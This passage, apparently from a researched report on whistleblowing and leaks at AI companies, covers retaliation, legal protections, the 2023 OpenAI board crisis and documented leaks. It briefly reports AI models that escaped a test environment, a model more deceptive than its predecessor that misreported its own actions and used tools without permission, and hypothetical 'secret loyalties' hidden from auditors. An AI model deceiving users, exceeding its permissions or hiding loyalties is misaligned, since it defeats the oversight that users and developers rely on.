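Meta also took action against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a critical memoir, by enforcing an arbitration clause in her contract that stopped her from promoting the book. Transformer reported that when she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned towards Facebook.

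OpenAI has used its own technology to look for the sources of leaks. AIWI says news emerged in February 2026 that the company's security team had a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave the tool news articles based on leaks, and it searched internal communications to identify which employees had been able to see the information.

A tool like this can't prove who spoke to a reporter. A list of everyone who could open a document is of little use if it has 2,000 names, but if only six people knew a secret, the company has a short list of suspects before it interviews anyone. This makes staff less likely to expose a secret loyalty, since leaders would probably tell as few people as possible about it, and each of them would be easy to trace.

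Such investigations have not stopped leaks. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. Fear of retaliation may encourage anonymous leaks, because someone who no longer feels safe complaining openly may still trust a reporter to protect their name.

### What happened to six named whistleblowers

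AIWI's 2026 collection also covers six people who spoke out under their own names after trying internal channels. The table combines AIWI's account with public information about the six people's later work.

| Person and employer | Concern | What happened to them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers; founded a group that investigates technology companies | Google ended the project |
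| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives' treatment of AI ethics research | Lost her job; founded an AI research institute | Google reorganised its work on responsible AI |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company hid evidence that its products caused harm | Left; founded a non-profit concerned with social media | Her testimony influenced EU and British laws |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle and workplace safety | Faced surveillance and sanctions; won two legal cases and about £10,000; still unemployed | His reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles |
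| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures | Apparently kept his job | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept selling the product |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Exit agreements and reckless development | Kept his vested equity in the end; founded a forecasting group | OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism |

Most of these people found a way to carry on working, and several became more influential. Krupski did not, although the courts ruled in his favour twice. He had been a service technician in Norway, without the reputation that helped Gebru and Kokotajlo attract funding for new organisations. His experience may be a better guide than theirs for a contractor who labels training data.

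The collection probably overstates how much whistleblowers achieve. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing 22 to publish, and all six named cases led to some change at the company. People who complained without result are less likely to appear in such a list. AIWI also credits Kokotajlo with influencing California's AI law, but says elsewhere that the direct effect of his case on policy is unknown.

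### Why companies guard confidentiality

AI companies have legitimate secrets. Their training methods are valuable to competitors, and a detailed description of how a model can help someone make a weapon might help someone make one. Transformer reports that executives fear broad whistleblower protections would make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Leaks can also make leaders less open with staff, as happened at Google over the value of the Maven contract.

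Companies defend non-disparagement clauses on the grounds that a former employee can publicly give their side of a dispute, while the company may be unable to answer without revealing private information or inviting a lawsuit. Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that most of what OpenAI had done was standard practice. This person thought that people who receive equity should expect to sign such a clause, and that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But the same person thought the seven-day deadline was unacceptable and that a release of claims should not contain a secret lifetime ban on criticism.

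Critics of OpenAI mostly accepted that it needed some secrecy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had signed at least three of the company's confidentiality agreements and considered them reasonable, but thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse. A promise to protect technical information doesn't have to stop anyone from calling the company reckless. Disputes are harder when confidential information is also evidence of danger, and the law has begun to limit what companies can demand in those cases.

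### What the law protects

Two sets of whistleblower protections written for AI or extended to it are in force as of December 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January. Since August, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, its main AI law. A US federal bill would go further than SB 53 in several respects, but Congress has not passed it.

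| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest safety risks | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a serious danger that the company failed to address properly |
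| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| What it leaves out | Reporters, contractors, most engineers, and lesser harms | Harms that are lawful, and AI used only for military or national security purposes | Reporters, outside evaluators, and breaches of state law |

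SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof.

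The other half of SB 53's protection may prove more useful. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they do. This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified, because a large company that breaks its own safety policy may now be breaking the law, and a safety employee can report it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

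SB 53 covers only people whose job involves the gravest safety risks, so a programmer who discovers the same problem by chance has less legal protection. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the authorities, but it offers little to someone worried about a danger that no law forbids. Transformer noted that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

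The EU directive covers many more people. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff can also go straight to the authorities, and the EU opened a secure channel for reports about AI in late 2025. Staff who go public keep their protection if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that an authority would be ineffective, or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

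The directive, however, only covers information about breaches of EU law. It would not cover an engineer in Paris who reports that the race to superintelligence is reckless, unless the company is also breaking one of those laws. It would also do little for most staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, who work in the United States under American employment law.

The US bill, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) criticize its wording in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, which supports the bill. They say a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately, so a company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

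Gitau and colleagues identified other gaps. The bill would not cover researchers at outside organisations that test models before release, because they don't work for the developer. An employee who refused an unlawful order, or helped a colleague make a report, would have no explicit protection either. Employees who faced retaliation would be entitled to twice their lost pay, but the bill does not mention equity, which could be most of an AI researcher's wealth. It also does not protect the visas of foreign staff, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

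The bill would override confidentiality agreements for protected reports. Employees would only have to show that their report contributed to the retaliation, and companies could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day Grassley introduced it (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action and only one co-sponsor among the committee's 23 members. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A broader House proposal from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains a section against retaliation,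 but it was still a discussion draft in June.

If an engineer in San Francisco discovered that executives had trained a secret loyalty into a model, the engineer's protection under current law would depend on their job. SB 53 would probably protect an engineer who works on the gravest safety risks for reporting to the attorney general that the company had lied about following its safety framework. An engineer who writes training code would have to rely on the older statute and identify a law that the executives had apparently broken. The federal bill would protect both engineers better, since a hidden loyalty in a widely used model is plausibly a danger to national security. None of the three measures would clearly protect either engineer for giving the evidence to a newspaper.

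### What the companies' own policies promise

Company policies can protect people and concerns that the law leaves out. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies covered illegal conduct, breaches of their safety frameworks, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements about AI. OpenAI's covered all of these except misleading statements, and xAI's covered only violations of law.

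OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also claimed to broadly protect staff who take concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, while xAI limited its protection to reports to a regulator. The companies were asked about journalists as well as regulators, but the policy passage OpenAI quoted refers only to government agencies. OpenAI added that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures and that it now used non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements.

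Outsiders can check few of these answers. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Of six companies, AIWI's *AI Companies* credited only OpenAI with publishing its policy. The others were Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral. Google pointed the Future of Life Institute to its public code of conduct, but said it also had several internal policies on whistleblowing. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy.

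AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, since a description of how to file a complaint contains no trade secrets. It also wants them to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them. None of the six did so when AIWI compared them, although a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published such statistics. When AIWI campaigned for greater openness, an AI company it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

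A good policy helps little if staff are afraid to ask about it. In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, who may not be typical, many did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected it was a trap. One former insider said managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on reporting concerns.

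## When have AI staff sided with their company's leaders?

The largest staff revolt at an AI company so far, by share of staff, supported its chief executive. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. By comparison, about 5% of Google's staff had signed the Maven petition. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI workers and some of the industry's most senior executives signed the same letter about the pace of AI development.

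### How OpenAI's staff brought Altman back

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. It had to protect the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told the independent directors that he didn't trust Altman. When they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

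Much of what the public knows about the memo comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. Sutskever confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had written it, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In an earlier deposition he said that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

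On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and three other directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Murati took over as interim chief executive, but the board replaced her two days later.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, prepared to hire anyone who left. By the morning after the dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary to hire them and buy out their OpenAI shares, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). One co-founder estimated that this would have cost about $25 billion.

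The staff sent their letter on the Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints it in full. The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs. They said they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the letter, and 747 out of 770 had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

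Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and all the directors who had voted against him except D'Angelo left the board. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Investors were also pressing for his return.

### Why they signed

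Some staff were clearly devoted to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Many others posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered with heart emojis, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. But these posts are weak evidence of what people privately thought of him, because Murati posted the same line after supplying much of the material against him.

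Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without him. The Information reported that by Saturday night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring him back. Many of those who signed on Monday therefore probably already knew that his return could rescue it. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report from that December, put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match employees' pay, but some doubted that it would.

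The same report suggests that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft. A former employee called the threat a bluff, according to Sohail, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. Still, the share sale can't explain all the signatures, because only 23 people didn't sign, and the signatories must have included many recent hires who had earned few shares to sell.

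The letter is mostly about the board. Its signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors did have written evidence, in Sutskever's memo, but they had not shown it to the staff. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes one reason the directors distrusted Altman. He had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Employees who knew none of this had good reason to think the board was acting arbitrarily.

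Many employees told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign the letter. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Her account is second-hand, and she had voted to dismiss Altman. The letter also created pressure, because once 700 people had signed, anyone who refused would be one of a few dozen known not to want Altman back, just as he seemed likely to return. Peer pressure is therefore probably a better explanation for the last 250 signatures than for the first 500.

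Others signed because they feared for the company. Sutskever testified that he had backtracked to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, told the jury she had expected that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Both gave their reasons more than a year after the event, and Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness against OpenAI. But neither gained anything obvious by admitting that they had supported Altman, whom they had come to criticise.

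More employees probably signed the letter out of fear that OpenAI would collapse than out of devotion to Altman. That fear would have affected both those who wanted to sell shares and those who cared about the mission. It could have persuaded even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days before he signed.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, staff of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Their one request, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

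The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), 1,273 two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders signed the petition. So did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development and that it hoped to contribute to the work. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

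The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share of staff | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% | 10 |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% | 51 |

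The shares are rough. LinkedIn may overstate OpenAI's size. Reports in March put its staff at about 4,500, which would raise its share to nearly 8%. Some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. Anthropic still had the highest share, and it was the company whose chief executive had signed. It may employ more people who worry about these risks, but its staff also had the least reason to think that signing would annoy their managers.

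When leaders sign a letter, their employees' signatures are weak evidence of who would defy them. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would defy its leaders if they thought it necessary. If half of those 100 and only nine of the other 900 sign a letter attacking the company, about 85% of the signatories would defy the leaders. If the leaders publish a letter of their own and half of each group signs it, only 10% of the signatories would defy them, the same share as in the whole company. "We Will Not Be Divided", whose signatories asked Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms, was closer to the first kind of letter.

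The real list included people who later broke with their employers. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day contains the names of Jacob Coxon, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai, Robert O'Callahan, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, all of whom left their companies and spoke out that year. Amodei's name is on it too, so no one could have predicted from the signatures who would resign. The copy also shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter of those who signed, did so anonymously even though senior executives had used their own names. Some may have been more worried about strangers or future employers than about their managers.

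The request also placed no immediate burden on the companies. It was addressed to the government and did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement.

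The statement is better evidence of what AI staff believe than of what they would do. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that people should take such agreement between bitter rivals seriously as a warning. Employees who fear their own industry's work may be more willing to disclose a danger their leaders are hiding, but signing this statement did not test that willingness.

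### Equity and mission can pull either way

In 2023 OpenAI's staff protected their chief executive from the board, the only body inside the company that could remove him. The same could happen at a company whose directors discovered that the chief executive had put a secret loyalty into a model. If they dismissed him and kept their evidence private, staff might well assume that the board had acted irrationally and demand him back. Showing staff the evidence would help only if it was strong. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that some of his claims were second-hand and that he had not checked them with the people involved.

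Employees who own shares have a financial reason to protect any leader whose departure would make the company less valuable. A scandal would also cost them money, including the person thinking of revealing it. But an employee who has already sold shares for several million dollars can afford to resign, and one who thinks a leader's conduct will eventually ruin the company has a financial reason to want that leader gone. The incentive to stay silent is probably strongest just before a share sale, such as the one planned at OpenAI that November.

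People can also cite a shared mission in support of either side. Toner thought OpenAI's mission might matter more than the company's survival, while Campbell signed the letter because she thought the mission depended on keeping the company together. Campbell left a year later, when OpenAI closed the safety team she worked on. Goldman (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support Musk's case in court, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the mission that attracted them.

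### Would loyal staff also hide wrongdoing?

Supporting a leader in an open dispute is very different from helping to conceal a crime. The employees who signed in 2023 took sides in a public argument about how the board had treated Altman, and nobody was asking them to deceive anyone. Fortune (2024) reported that an outside law firm later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, and the former directors have since testified that safety procedures were among their concerns. Even so, an employee could reasonably have wanted Altman back without approving of anything improper.

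Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence for this reply, because their public loyalty to Altman did not stop them from reporting him privately. When they thought he was dishonest, both secretly helped to give the evidence to the board, which could act on it. Both then signed the letter demanding his return, and both repeated their criticism under oath in 2026. Murati testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

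Their example is less reassuring about what happens after someone makes a report. They knew more about the allegations than almost anyone else at OpenAI, but they backed down within days when the company seemed likely to collapse, and did not publish what they knew.

One person is enough to expose a secret, and even when most OpenAI staff signed a letter supporting Sam Altman in November 2023, 23 did not. But an executive planning to build a secret loyalty into an AI model would choose the most loyal people to help, so the sceptics might never learn of it. If someone did reveal it, colleagues with shares in the company might still support the executive until they saw proof.

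## What internal documents have leaked, and how?

Insiders at AI companies have given reporters rulebooks, executives' memos and accounts of safety testing that their employers wanted to keep private. They have seldom given anyone what a rival would most want, such as a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its training methods or details of its security. The best-documented loss of technical secrets was a theft by a Google engineer who was starting his own company. Government officials and the companies themselves have also supplied some of the same kind of news, and readers often can't tell who the source was.

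### Documents and accounts given to reporters

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases drawn mostly from press reports.

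AIWI attributes the leak to an anonymous Meta employee. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* says only that the standards "somehow" reached Reuters. A contractor could also have supplied them. The source's identity mattered little once Meta had confirmed the text, because nobody then had to trust the leaker's account. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could see why Meta had kept the rules confidential but found it frustrating, because documents like this are some of the best guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

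Other leaks consist only of what people tell a reporter. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for testing its flagship models from months to days. Testers said that in one six-month test, they didn't find dangerous capabilities until two months in. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. METR, an outside group that evaluates models for OpenAI, corroborated the account, according to AIWI. At least one of the eight had tested OpenAI's o3 model, but AIWI doesn't say how many were employees and how many were outside testers.

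Memos from OpenAI's leaders have leaked as well. In December 2025 WIRED obtained an internal Slack message from the chief strategy officer while reporting that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. At least two researchers had quit, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote as he left that his team was torn between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". In November 2026 The Information reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using OpenAI's systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, and had warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

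Leaks about a company can also come from the other side of a negotiation. In early 2026 Reuters and others revealed Anthropic's private dispute with the Pentagon. Their six sources included senior officials at the Pentagon and elsewhere in the administration, who had their own reasons to publicize it. Some of Anthropic's engineers were uneasy about the dispute, but that is not evidence that any of them spoke to reporters.

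### AIWI's 16 anonymous cases

AIWI has made the most systematic attempt to collect such leaks. It chose to publish 22 of more than 70 cases, concentrating on those about AI safety or frontier AI companies (AIWI). Sixteen of the 22 are anonymous, and they come from 30 anonymous cases that AIWI was tracking.

| When | Company | What came out | Who the sources were, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
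| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Claims that Altman had lied to the board | Named and anonymous insiders, in over 250 interviews |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Shorter safety tests | Eight people familiar with the testing |
| Apr 2025 | xAI | Claims that officials used the Grok chatbot to look for criticism of Trump in federal workers' messages | Nearly 20 people, including federal employees |
| May 2025 | Meta | Problems with its largest Llama 4 model, and a specially tuned version used for benchmarks | Meta engineers |
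| May–Jul 2025 | xAI | Changes to Grok's instructions | xAI employees |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | xAI | The unusual award of a $200 million Pentagon contract | A former Pentagon contracting official |
| Aug 2025 | Meta | Chatbot rules on flirting with children | A Meta employee |
| Sep 2025 | xAI | Users' requests for child abuse material | More than 30 data annotators |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoenas against non-profit critics | Named non-profit leaders, a named employee and unnamed sources |
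| Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Slow progress on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project | Three people directly involved |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Reluctance to publish research on economic harms | Four people familiar with the matter |
| From Jan 2026 | Anthropic | Its dispute with the Pentagon | Six people, including senior officials |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Musk's push for sexual content in Grok | More than half a dozen former X and xAI employees |
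| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | A version of ChatGPT used to trace leaks | One person familiar with the matter |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | The end of its mission alignment team | Insiders at OpenAI |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | The departure of half its founders | Current and former staff |

AIWI's summary attributes six of these cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. Meta accounts for two and Anthropic for one.

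AIWI clearly identifies the sources as current or former staff of the company or its sister company, X, in only seven of the 16 cases. In three, they were wholly or partly government officials or federal workers. The sources in the other six are mixed or unclear. The people who talked about Stargate, for example, could have worked for any of the companies involved. The 16 cases therefore can't all be counted as leaks by AI staff. Some people in them also spoke openly, including the non-profit leaders on whom the subpoena story depended heavily and one OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, who criticised the company.

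AIWI also writes that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. The comparison is weak because business reporters routinely quote unnamed sources, while named whistleblowers are rare, and AIWI had so far published only six named cases of the 70 or more it had found. The collection also has no comparable count for earlier years, so it can't show whether leaks are becoming more common.

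AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies to confirm any of it. It supports whistleblowers and campaigns for laws to protect them, so it may have favoured cases in which insiders look useful. It also overstates the underlying reporting in a few of its summaries, including its account of the xAI annotators.

### Disclosures under the employee's own name

When people leak under their own names, outsiders can judge who is speaking and what that person could have known. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided in 2022 that LaMDA, a language model he had helped create, was sentient. He presented his case inside the company, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, rejected it. Lemoine then went to The Washington Post, Fortune (2022) reported. He had also hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoken to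 a member of the House Judiciary Committee, and Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality (*LaMDA Comes Alive?*). Google fired him that summer after he published transcripts of his conversations with the model, according to Bove (2023).

The transcripts gave the public an unusual look at a model that few outsiders had used, but they were poor evidence for Lemoine's claim that it was sentient. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that, according to a note in the document, parts of the final interview had been edited "for readability and flow". Google replied that it had found no evidence that the model was sentient and plenty that it wasn't. Lemoine was evidently sincere, since he lost his job over the claim, but an insider's willingness to defy the company doesn't show that they are right about what they found.

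Shane Jones of Microsoft made claims that were easier for others to check. He spent months testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, and DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. According to Jones, the product could add harmful content to images even when the request was harmless. For example, typing only "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexually objectified woman. He complained that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, even for children, despite known risks (WHDH).

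Microsoft first told Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December 2023 he posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and Microsoft's legal team demanded that he delete it. Fortune (2024) reported that he complied but then took his concerns to the Senate Commerce Committee and the attorney general of Washington state. In March 2024 he published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading marketing, and wrote to Microsoft's board.

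Anyone with access to the image generator could try Jones's prompts, so his letters revealed few technical secrets. They did reveal that an employee had warned Microsoft about the problem and that the company had kept selling the product. This limited disclosure may help explain why Jones apparently kept his job while Lemoine, who published internal transcripts, did not. But they worked for different companies, and Jones also went to public authorities, which makes punishing an employee riskier for the employer.

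### Testimony from groups of workers

Reporters can protect individual sources better when many people describe the same thing. In September 2025 Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers, many of them annotators, or "tutors", who review material to train the Grok chatbot. Grok had a "spicy" setting for images and video and an avatar that could undress on command. Some workers said they had seen AI-generated images of child sexual abuse at work.

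Of the more than 30 workers interviewed, 12 described sexually explicit content, including requests for child abuse images, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Futurism's *Grok's Populi* gives the same number. AIWI incorrectly says that all of the workers reported such requests, though twelve consistent accounts are still much harder to dismiss than one. AIWI also says that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects them, while other AI companies filed about 67,000 reports relating to AI. xAI's figure is for the year before the interviews, so it doesn't establish what the company did about the material its workers saw in 2025.

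xAI's annotators had a narrow view of the company, but they could see what users asked Grok for and how it responded. These low-ranking workers could therefore report on a danger that few people outside the company could measure.

In February 2026, in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network, said xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. Musk had promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. The safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to AIWI. The former employees also supplied internal documents, so The Washington Post could check their recollections against company records.

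French police searched xAI's offices days after the article appeared. AIWI lists the search among the article's effects, but the timing alone doesn't show that the article caused it. AIWI also describes the criminal investigations as expanding, which implies they had already begun.

### Accident and theft

Some internal information has become public without anyone deciding to reveal it. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that Grok promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide". The change became apparent from Grok's answers to the public, and xAI blamed a rogue employee. In July, summaries of Grok's reasoning showed the model consulting Musk's personal views before it answered. Anonymous employees then gave reporters an analysis of the code, and xAI blamed a related failure on "deprecated instructions"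 in a legal letter to lawmakers.

This is the closest the leaks come to a secret loyalty, since a widely used model was giving special weight to the opinions of the man who controlled it. Staff helped explain what had happened, but the first evidence came from the product. That is only mildly reassuring, because whoever was responsible made little effort to hide the behaviour. In the experiment by Lamerton and Roger described earlier, auditors failed to detect loyalties that the researchers had trained models to hide.

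Theft differs from public leaking because the thief wants as few people as possible to know. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began uploading its confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages within about a year. They described Google's custom AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

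A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). On the judge's findings, Ding stole the secrets for a private venture rather than for a state. The theft was not a protest, since Ding raised no concern about Google's conduct and revealed nothing to the public.

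### Two stories from late 2026

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The details came from the company rather than a leak. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave them in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. She said it would also go ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

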